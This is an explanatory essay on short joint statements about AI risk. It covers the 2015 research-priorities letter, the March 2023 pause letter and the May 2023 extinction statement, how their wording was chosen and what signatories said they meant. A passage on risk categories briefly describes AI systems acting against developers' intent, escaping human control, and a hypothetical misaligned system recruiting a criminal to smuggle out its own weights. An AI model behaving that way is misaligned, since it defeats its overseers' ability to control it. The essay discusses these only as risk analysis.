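# Short joint statements on AI risk: how they were worded to win signatures, and what the signatories meant

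## What a joint statement is and what a signature commits its signer to

A joint statement is a text that a few people write and many people sign. Scientists used the form in the twentieth century to warn governments about nuclear weapons, and since 2023 researchers, company executives and public figures have used it to warn about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the AI statements run to pages, and others are one sentence long. Some organisers call theirs an open letter. Anyone who signs one is a signatory, whether or not they helped write it.

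A long list of eminent signatories to a statement is evidence only that they were willing to stand behind its particular words. How much an outsider can learn from that about what experts think depends on how the wording was chosen and how much signing commits a person to.

### How the words come about

Usually a small group writes a draft and shows it to a few people whose names will carry weight. A famous early signatory who dislikes a phrase has some power to get it changed. Then the organisers freeze the text. They more or less have to, since any later edit would put people's names under something they had not read. After that, people can only sign the text as it is or decline to sign.

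The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, hosted the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told Canadian parliamentarians that he had initiated it. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that a few high-profile experts saw the sentence first, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. The organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

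When people must take or leave a statement as written, and sign only if they accept every claim in it, adding a claim can shrink the pool of possible signatories but not enlarge it. Suppose a virologist worries that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, and a computer scientist worries that nobody will be able to switch off a future system. Both can sign a sentence that calls AI dangerous. If the drafters add that terrorists are the reason, they may lose the computer scientist. If they add that companies should stop building larger systems, they may lose the virologist, who only wanted a check on who gets access.

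Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave Roose much the same reason for keeping the 2023 sentence to 22 words. He wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the nature of the risks or how to prevent them, and he thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. Such cutting produces lowest-common-denominator wording, which contains only what every intended signatory could accept.

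Real signatories are less strict than those in the simple model. In interviews for *Why They're Worried* (2023), few signatories of the March 2023 pause letter said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of it. People put up with sentences they dislike for the sake of one they care about. Someone who wants strong action may also refuse to sign a text that demands nothing. Shorter statements therefore tend to win more signatures, but not always.

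Strictly, a signature commits its signer to publicly accepting the words above the names, and the interviews suggest that even this commitment can be loose in practice. Signing does not commit anyone to the organisers' preamble or press release, to other signatories' reasons, or to backing a particular law later. To learn more about what a signatory meant, readers need a gloss, which is the signatory's own account of what they took the text to say.

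### Four things a text may assert

Drafters of a warning can make four kinds of claim. They can say that a risk exists, state how bad and how likely the harm would be, name the mechanism by which AI would cause it, and propose a remedy, such as research funding, a licence, a pause or a prohibition.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Someone can be sure that a risk exists and have no idea how probable it is. People can want the same pause because of quite different mechanisms, or agree on the mechanism and disagree about what to do. Remedies are usually expensive, since somebody has to pay for a licence or give up a product, while agreeing that risks exist costs a company very little.

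Reporters immediately noticed the gaps in the 2023 sentence. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, from the German broadcaster DW, listed what was missing: what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought they were, how to reduce them and who should be responsible for doing so. This list is close to the four claims above and usefully adds who must act. DW was a little unfair about severity, since extinction is as severe as a harm can be. The signatories left out how likely they thought it was.

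### Misuse, loss of control, accident, concentration of power

Four mechanisms come up again and again in the debate over these texts.

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI, as when a hacker uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and cannot stop them from pursuing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes it as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An accident is harm that neither the user nor the system aimed at. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

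When the risk is concentration of power, the danger comes from the AI's owners, and the AI may work exactly as they wish. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a small number of people who use a huge AI workforce to seize existing institutions, or who grow so rich that those institutions stop mattering.

Experts do not all categorise AI risks the same way. The international report puts loss of control under "malfunctions", together with everyday unreliability such as made-up facts and faulty code. Shah and colleagues sort risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, which is the user in misuse, the AI system in misalignment and nobody in mistakes. They use "misalignment" broadly, to include loss of control, and mean that the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. A separate category, structural risks, covers harms that arise among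 many people, organisations and systems and that no single party could have prevented by behaving differently. They also warn that the categories overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

They sort the risks this way because each group calls for different countermeasures. To limit misuse, a developer can protect the model from theft, vet its users and watch for suspicious requests. To address misalignment, it needs better ways to supervise what the system learns, as well as safeguards that treat the system as an untrusted insider. Ordinary testing can prevent many mistakes, while structural risks often require new norms or institutions that no single developer can create. So when the drafters of a joint statement leave out how the harm would happen, they also leave open which remedy to use.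 These remedies can conflict. For example, a licensing scheme that leaves only three companies in the field may reassure someone who fears misuse but alarm someone who fears concentrated power.

### What organisers want from a short text

If a sentence leaves so much out, why publish it? Organisers give two reasons, and the preamble to the 2023 statement contains both.

One purpose of a joint statement is to make a view easier to express. The Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that its statement should help to overcome this obstacle. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was a taboo topic and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who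 had until then expressed such worries only in private. These are the organisers' own accounts, so they are better evidence of motive than of how strong the taboo was. Still, a list of signatories would plausibly help, because several hundred researchers who raise extinction together are harder to dismiss as eccentric than one who raises it alone.

The other reason is to create common knowledge in the technical sense, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory are all worried, but each believes they are the only one. A confidential letter telling each of them that the other nine are worried too would correct that belief, but they still wouldn't know whether the others had received such a letter, and might go on keeping quiet. A public list of names removes that doubt, because everyone can see it and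 can see that everyone else can.

Organisers used the phrase again in 2025, in the preamble to a call for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The drafters hoped to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to build it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the preamble in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

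A joint statement makes it common knowledge only that its signatories accept the text, though. After May 2023 everyone could know that Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies accepted one sentence about extinction, but the list of signatures didn't show whether they had the same catastrophe in mind.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Legal theory calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Cass Sunstein (1995) described how the parties to a legal controversy agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. Two judges may both hold that a factory must pay for a poisoned well, one because payment deters polluters and the other because the factory did wrong, and neither has to persuade the other. In Sunstein's view, people who cannot agree on an abstraction turn to something more particular.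 He thought this helped keep society stable and let people who differ show one another respect.

In a later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguished two kinds of such agreement. People may agree on a particular practice while differing about the theory behind it, as the two judges did, or agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, while differing about what it requires. The same distinction applies to joint statements. A demand for a six-month pause is agreement on a particular practice, which people can support because of different fears. A declaration that some danger deserves priority is agreement on a formula, and its signatories may disagree once somebody drafts a law.

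Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommended incompletely theorized agreement for AI policy two years before the pause letter. They were addressing the dispute between scholars who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and scholars who worry about far more capable future systems. They argued that such an agreement is appropriate when the underlying dispute looks intractable, at least in the time available, and a shared practical problem needs urgent action. They thought both camps could back, for example, rules for military AI, measures against AI-made disinformation, or more caution about publishing research that others could misuse.

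Stix and Maas base their argument on the assumption that a united community has more influence on policy than a divided one. They support it with three historical examples. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. A network of scientists who maintained a high level of consensus on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nanotechnology researchers feuded publicly in the early 2000s and arguably lost political influence as a result. Three examples are thin evidence, and Stix and Maas are suitably tentative about the effect of fragmentation in the nanotechnology case.

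Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can break down without warning when circumstances change, because the parties never examine where their agreement ends. It is also a stopgap, and by settling early on one policy the parties may cut short the conversation that would have led them all to prefer another. Stix and Maas also admit that their recommendation presumes that AI issues are urgent and the disputes intractable, which others may contest.

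Stix and Maas warn most sharply against vagueness. A government can enact an agreement on a certification scheme with named safety tests, but not an agreement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development". If the parties settle at that middling level of generality, Stix and Maas write, they stop arguing about principles but have no policy to show for it. This warning conflicts with the advice to keep a text short, because the concrete detail that makes an agreement useful also makes fewer people willing to sign it. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used a harsher term, "spurious unanimity", for a shared preference that rests on conflicting beliefs and values which happen to cancel out.

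### A precedent from 2015

An open letter of January 2015 already showed the trade-off. It followed a private conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, wrote that AI leaders and researchers from other fields discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI there and came away with a set of research priorities. In the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), the signatories recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) gave examples of such research in an attached paper and said the list was not exhaustive.

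CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre dated 11 January, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatories by the time *AI Magazine* printed it in its winter issue, and the institute's page now shows 11,251, so almost all of them signed a text that was already finished.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who had long warned that superintelligent machines could end humanity, were early signatories. So were Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who were both sceptical of such fears. LeCun was not among the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk when it appeared eight years later.

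The four kinds of claim largely explain how they could all sign. On the existence of a risk, the letter's drafters wrote only of "potential pitfalls", after a passage on the possible end of disease and poverty. They didn't specify how serious the pitfalls were or how they would arise, so Yudkowsky could think of extinction and LeCun of unreliable software. As a remedy, they proposed research in fields ranging from economics and law to computer security, and they asked nobody to stop anything. Many of the signatories were researchers, so supporting a call for more research required little sacrifice. Still, the letter offered a remedy, and the attached paper spelled out what the money might fund, which makes it considerably more substantial than the empty principles that Stix and Maas had in mind.

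The main texts since then, in order of date, are these:

- March 2023: the pause letter, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month halt to the development of the largest AI models.
- 30 May 2023: the Statement on AI Risk, the Center for AI Safety's single sentence about extinction.
- 2024: "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in the journal *Science* with a long list of authors.
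- 2024: Senate Bill 1047, a Californian bill and not a joint statement, which tested what signatories would support as law.
- October 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence, in which the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories called for a conditional prohibition.
- 28 July 2026: Pacing the Frontier, a request to the US government about tools for pacing, that is, deliberately setting the speed of AI development; The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of company employees who had signed at launch, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 a day later.

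## The pause letter of March 2023

The 2015 letter had not asked anyone to stop their work, but in March 2023 the same institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had just released GPT-4, its most capable language model so far. The institute wanted shared safety rules in place before anyone trained a more powerful model.

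The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is about two pages long, which gave the drafters room for several fears and several remedies, and people with little else in common signed it. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then asked some of them why. The signatories' answers are better evidence of what they meant than a list of names.

### The demand

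The drafters called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the drafters wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

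The drafters also tried to keep the demand narrow. They wanted to stop the race towards ever larger "black-box models", whose inner workings nobody can follow, but not AI development in general. Labs could keep making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more robust. They also quoted OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their computing power grew, and they replied that "that point is now".

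Parts of the demand are loose, though. "At least 6 months" sets a minimum but no maximum, so people who wanted a short break could sign, as could people who expected the pause to last for decades because they believed no protocol would meet the standard sooner.

"More powerful than GPT-4" is also vague. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell exactly where the line was. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained about the phrase within days, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

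### Which parts appeal to which worry

Parts of the letter are flat assertions. It states that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity, and that labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control.

The letter switched to questions to describe how the harm would happen. It asked whether people should let machines flood their sources of information with lies and propaganda, and whether to automate every job, including the satisfying ones. It also asked whether to build nonhuman minds that could one day outsmart and replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

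Using questions was clever because a signatory did not have to believe in all four dangers, or rank them. They had only to think that at least one was too important to leave to the companies. The drafters then stated this directly, writing that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

Their list of policies is just as broad. Here is roughly how the worries, the passages and the policies line up:

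| Worry | Where the drafters raise it | Policies that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and other misuse | The question about untruth in our information channels | Watermarks and other ways to trace synthetic media and leaked models |
| Lost jobs and social upheaval | The question about automating all the jobs | Well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption |
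| Loss of control | The questions about nonhuman minds and control of civilisation | Public money for technical safety research; tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power |
| Accidents and faulty products | The complaint about unpredictable black-box models | Audits, certification and liability for harm |
| Concentrated power | The line about unelected tech leaders | New regulators dedicated to AI |

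The pause itself is much less even-handed. It would have stopped labs from training new models while GPT-4 stayed on sale, and a fraudster could have gone on using it to write scam emails. Halting training directly addresses the fear that a future system will escape human control, at least for a while. For people worried about propaganda from models that already exist, the pause provides extra time at best, and they have to rely on the letter's list of policies. The rest of the text gave people who weren't mainly afraid of future systems a reason to sign anyway.

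### Who wrote it and how the institute collected names

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter. They consulted AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, as well as the heads of several AI non-profits. Everyone else first heard of the text when the institute asked them to sign it, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

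Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, told Reuters that Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, had no part in drafting the letter. But Musk's foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry some weeks before publishing the letter. Somebody shared the text on social media before the planned release, and pranksters added names to the list. Vice found that the fake signatures included those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer. The institute blamed the early leak, improved its checks and said all the names at the top of the list were genuine.

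The totals from the first weeks are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The institute's copy of 5 May shows 27,565, while the two MIT students, writing at about the same time, gave a figure of over 50,000. The larger number may include signatures not yet checked, but that is a guess.

The prominent names are more informative than the number of signatures. They include Bengio and Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, three research scientists at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and the heads of some smaller AI companies, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, which was a serious gap because the pause depended on those companies.

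### The institute's own account of what it meant

The institute published its FAQ on 31 March. The answers give only the organisers' interpretation of the letter, and the institute warned that they did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

In it they described the demand as a six-month pause, omitting the words "at least". They suggested that regulators could measure a system's power by the total computation used to train it, and apply the pause above some threshold. They thought that only a very small number of companies could train such models, so almost nobody else would notice, and that other countries could not catch up in six months.

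The Future of Life Institute also conceded that the policies in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but said that the proposed pause could help create the political will for them. On this account, the demand was partly a means of getting attention, and would have had some of its intended effect even if every lab ignored it. When critics accused the institute of neglecting present harms, it answered that discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the environment, and the concentration of economic power were all deeply concerning, though the letter does not mention discrimination or the environment.

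The institute cited the precedent of the Asilomar biologists, who had halted some of their experiments until they agreed on rules. Companies would probably not do the same, because they have competitors and investors to think about. The institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt unable to stop alone, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove the pressure to continue.

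Some signatories had begun to hedge by then, and the institute addressed this in its FAQ: "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK." The institute thought full consensus on such difficult issues was not possible.

### What early signatories told two students

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, the MIT students, tested how far the disagreement went. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They offered each a 30-minute interview or, for those short of time, one of two online forms. They sent 143 emails, got 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. Every interviewee read and approved how the paper represented them.

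Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he did not believe anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause".

It is harder to say whether the signatories wanted a pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". More than a few respondents, however, doubted that a six-month pause was realistic or even the right step. Perilli went further. Although the letter he signed asked OpenAI to pause the training of its next model, he said he did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing".

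Other signatories disagreed with most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a roboticist in Johannesburg, described a less extreme attitude, in which you weigh up a document like this and find that on average it matches what you believe. Struckman and Kupiec took this attitude to be the consensus.

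These signatories all agreed that AI was moving too fast, and they signed mostly to be heard by one of three audiences. Some were thinking of developers, who are in a race that none of them can safely leave. Reiner said the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others were thinking of regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, who researches how to make models behave predictably in new situations, would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

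Their fears all came from the fact that nobody really understands how large models work. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), explained that this is dangerous because a designer specifies a goal without knowing beforehand how the system will achieve it. Winfield called the whole approach "bad engineering".

Beyond that the respondents went in many directions:

- Most interviewees brought up lost jobs. Perilli, who had worked on one of the world's biggest automation projects, said he had never before felt that a technology put jobs at serious risk.
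- Several feared deliberate misuse. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails, Rosman worried about cloned voices in fake kidnappings and about chemical agents that could kill many people, and Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about weapons.
- Some feared false information and a general loss of trust, or people growing attached to chatbots.
- Others were angry about who gains and who pays. Reiner thought a few companies were close to being more powerful than the largest nations. Winfield objected to the low pay and lack of psychological support for content moderators in poor countries.
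- Very few mentioned the environment.

Struckman and Kupiec do not give the number of signatories who saw a threat to humanity. They write that almost none had much hope of a pause, nor did "a large majority" envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Read literally, this could mean that nearly half did envision it. But they also write that only "a few" shared the letter's existential focus while many were far more preoccupied with present problems, so they probably mean that most did not. MIT News, in its summary of a Wired article, gives the result as "relatively few" who worried about a looming threat to humanity. An exact count is even less likely because neither of the two online forms included a question about extinction.

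People can also care more about present problems without thinking that extinction is a fantasy. Vardi said that doomsday "is not upon us" and declined to say whether it was coming. Struckman and Kupiec put the point more carefully in a shorter version they later wrote for a computing magazine. They wrote that many interviewees neither expected nor advocated a pause, and that existential risk was not their primary concern. That wording fits views like Vardi's and is probably safer to rely on.

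James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few signatories whose main fear was extinction. He thought even a 1% chance was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4. Vardi and Isola talked about regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, whereas Barto wanted strong rules for industry that left research alone. No signatory was willing to trust the free market entirely, but they agreed on little else about a remedy.

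The study has obvious weaknesses, most of which Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. They wrote it for an MIT course and posted it without peer review. Their sample was tiny, MIT was overrepresented, and one interviewee, a former Microsoft executive, had not signed the letter. Three-quarters of the people they contacted did not take part, and those who felt uneasy about signing may have been more willing, or less willing, to explain themselves than those who simply agreed with the text. The interviews are therefore no basis for estimating what share of the signatories feared extinction. But they are enough to establish that some early, expert signatories rejected the letter's demand, its reasons or both, so a signature is not reliable evidence of agreement with the letter.

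### Signatories who explained themselves in public

A few signatories published their own interpretations of the letter. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell said that many people had misunderstood it. He argued that technology was moving very fast and governments slowly, so a pause was needed to let regulation catch up. His account is milder than the letter, on which he had been consulted. In the letter, the pause was meant for writing safety protocols, with government policy to proceed "in parallel". Russell also spoke of pausing the release of more powerful models, while the drafters had asked only for a halt to training.

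In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, Robert O'Callahan (2023), a Google employee speaking for himself, listed reasons that were not his, which few signatories do. He was not signing out of admiration for Musk or the institute, to build hype around language models, or to give one company an advantage over another. He also did not think a pause would solve everything, and he was not confident that it would happen.

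O'Callahan, in contrast to Vardi, signed because he agreed with the letter and thought its proposals would probably do good. He noticed that its supporters feared different things. Some, like Eliezer Yudkowsky, were convinced that AI would destroy humanity, while others worried about mass unemployment or about malicious people using powerful AI. O'Callahan considered all of these valid reasons to slow down, though he doubted that doom was guaranteed.

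In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported another reason for signing, from a friend in academic AI who had long been sceptical about AI doom. The friend and his colleagues had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT, which GPT-4 made obsolete a few months later. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just enough to get papers into conferences. O'Callahan thought the joke was beneath him. The friend's complaint is more respectable than the joke made it sound, because there is reason to want a slower pace if safety researchers can never finish studying one model before the next arrives.

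### The researchers in the footnotes

The drafters cited twelve works to support the claim that AI poses profound risks, and some of the people they cited were furious. The works ranged from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of ever larger language models.

The researchers credited on the parrots paper, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Mitchell, replied in a joint statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter, including the call for watermarks and the line about unelected tech leaders, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these parts. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines.

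They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and be accountable for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and the moderators who filter the outputs. They disliked the idea of a pause because it treats AI development as "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

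DAIR's charge that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" is too strong. The letter's first question is about propaganda, and the watermarks that the critics welcomed are meant to deal with synthetic media. The critics were right, however, that the drafters proposed nothing for exploited workers or artists.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a different complaint. The drafters had cited her paper on how AI already in use could affect decisions on climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. She told Reuters that AI does not need human-level intelligence to make those risks worse. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the drafters also cited, stood by the letter and said it was sensible to think about unlikely events with devastating consequences.

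Tegmark argued in defence that a citation means only that the researchers endorse that one sentence, not the letter. That is a fair rule for footnotes, but the claim in this sentence, that AI can pose "profound risks", is so general that Bostrom and Bender can both support it while meaning quite different things.

The parrots authors sounded much like some of the signatories. Winfield was as angry as they were about the treatment of content moderators, and Reiner was as worried about the power of a few companies. Both signed because the letter would get attention, while the parrots authors refused because they objected to what it would draw attention to.

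### Worried people who did not sign

Other researchers shared the drafters' fear but did not sign. Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that AI was an existential risk and close enough that "we ought to be working very hard right now" on it. Yet Fortune (2023) reported in May that he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" because China would not stop if the United States did. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety. Hinton was still working for Google when the letter came out, so his doubts about a pause may not have been his only reason for not signing.

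Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later gave similar reasons for not signing. He said that only companies that signed would have stopped, and nobody would have monitored them. He also thought a long moratorium might make things worse, because chips would keep improving and far more people would be able to build powerful systems once it ended.

O'Callahan thought the same two objections, China and improving hardware, were the strongest against a pause. On China, he answered that Western-aligned countries led in training large models, controlled the best chips and had most of the top researchers, and that the Chinese government dislikes social disruption and would probably be careful. He accepted that capability could jump suddenly after a pause, but thought this was unlikely to outweigh the benefits. Both sides were guessing how governments and companies would behave, and people with the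 same fear of AI could reasonably guess differently.

Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted training to stop until researchers knew how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, enforced by military strikes on data centres if necessary. Nate Soares, the executive director of Yudkowsky's research institute, did sign.

Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI working on AI safety, and he had not signed the letter when he wrote his post. He did not think extreme caution about AI was absurd, and he said that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to change his mind. But he asked the signatories whether they would also have paused the printing press, why the pause should last six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to start again, and whether they had been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until the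 week before.

Aaronson admitted that Yudkowsky's followers had consistent answers to all of these questions, though he did not share their view. They think AI differs from every earlier technology because it could outclass us as we outclass orangutans, and that a six-month pause is far too short but better than nothing. He was puzzled by the people who mocked both GPT's abilities and predictions of an AI apocalypse, and then signed the letter.

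The interviews partly solve Aaronson's puzzle. A signatory who thinks GPT-4 is stupid can still want a pause, because companies are putting a stupid and persuasive system into everything. This is roughly Winfield's complaint about engineering. Aaronson's question about when to resume is harder to answer, and the letter addresses it only with the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt".

By the end of May, Hinton, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman had signed the much shorter Statement on AI Risk, along with many other leading figures who, Meyer (2023) noted in Fortune, had not signed the pause letter. The word "pause" stayed unpopular in the industry. In July 2026, Pacing the Frontier asked for ways to "pace" development instead, for signatories who, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune, "don't want a pause".

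### Musk's company, and what became of the pause

Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left it on poor terms in 2018. Some people suspected from the start that he had signed the letter to hold back a competitor, a suspicion Tegmark called "quite hilarious". Fortune (2023) reported that by mid-July 2023 Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, with the stated aim of understanding the universe.

This looks bad, but it doesn't settle what he meant by signing in March. The letter had asked for a pause that included all key actors, and he may have sincerely wanted everyone to stop but been unwilling to stop alone. It is equally possible that he never intended to stop.

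No lab adopted the pause. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term. The letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI, voters were telling pollsters they were worried, and the White House had obtained safety commitments from technology companies. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the letter, since ChatGPT was also alarming people. Still, the outcome is close to what Kwon and Winfield had told the students they hoped for, and neither had been counting on a pause.

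## The Statement on AI Risk of May 2023

The pause letter was two pages long, and some of its signatories disagreed with most of it. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety asked people to sign a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the rest places this "alongside" other risks to whole societies, for which the drafters gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

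The 22-word statement did not ask anyone to stop work, and Altman, Hassabis and Hinton, none of whom had signed the March letter, signed it. Within two days, a well-known signatory announced that he did not believe all of it.

### Where the sentence came from

In a 2026 interview with Henri Mattila for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger repeated that he had initiated the statement. Krueger had assumed AI was centuries away until 2012, when he learned about deep learning, the method behind today's large models. He went into the field half hoping that the leading researchers would explain why he need not worry about extinction, but found that hardly anyone there had thought about it.

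By 2023 Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge. On the day of publication, the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien described him more modestly, as an academic who had helped push for the text. Both descriptions are probably right, since Krueger started the project and the Center organised it. Krueger told O'Brien that people used to mock him for his concerns. He thought some scientists had kept quiet because they did not want to seem to claim that AI was conscious or "doing something magic".

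Hinton was one of the few scientists who saw the sentence before it reached the laboratories. He had left Google that month to speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. Roose counted more than 350 signatories on the first day, and TIME's article *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number at more than 500.

The signatories came from an unusually wide range of backgrounds. O'Brien noted that they included Microsoft's chief technology and chief science officers and two Google executives in charge of AI policy. Both companies had rejected the pause two months before. The Center for AI Safety also lists Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the philosopher Peter Singer. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the center pointed out in its press release.

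Hendrycks had a menu of interventions but kept it out of the sentence so as not to dilute its message. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published in June, sorted the sources of catastrophe into four categories, starting with malicious use. The Center for AI Safety's online summary of the paper, *AI Risk*, recommends three measures against malicious use alone: better biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, and legal liability for developers.

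The Center also published its detailed views, but under three names instead of 350. Separating the two seems sensible, because a company executive who would never sign a call for developer liability could still sign the one-sentence statement.

The disadvantage was that the sentence gave governments nothing definite to accept or refuse. Krueger told Mattila that he had hoped for a bigger reaction from them. He then helped found the UK's AI Safety Institute but soon left, partly because he could not keep speaking to the public while working there, and partly because he thought its research and safety testing were inadequate to the risk.

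### The wording, phrase by phrase

**"The risk of extinction".** The drafters gave no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign, as can Krueger, who told Mattila that on the current path the end of humanity is more likely than not. A low estimate is little reason to refuse. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. People can want governments to work on that risk while expecting that everything will turn out fine.

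The drafters also wrote "the risk", as if everyone already agreed that there was one, and claimed only that reducing it should be a priority. A hurried reader can miss the bolder claim, that the risk exists, because the drafters assumed it.

Extinction is also narrower than catastrophe. Krueger's worst cases include futures in which people survive but AI runs society and treats them as we treat pets or farm animals. Strictly speaking, the sentence doesn't cover those futures.

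The phrase "from AI" doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so it can cover both misuse and loss of control. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) called the phrase ambiguous but thought it implied an autonomous rogue agent. Many readers probably took it that way, though the wording doesn't require it, just as "deaths from guns" doesn't imply that guns act on their own.

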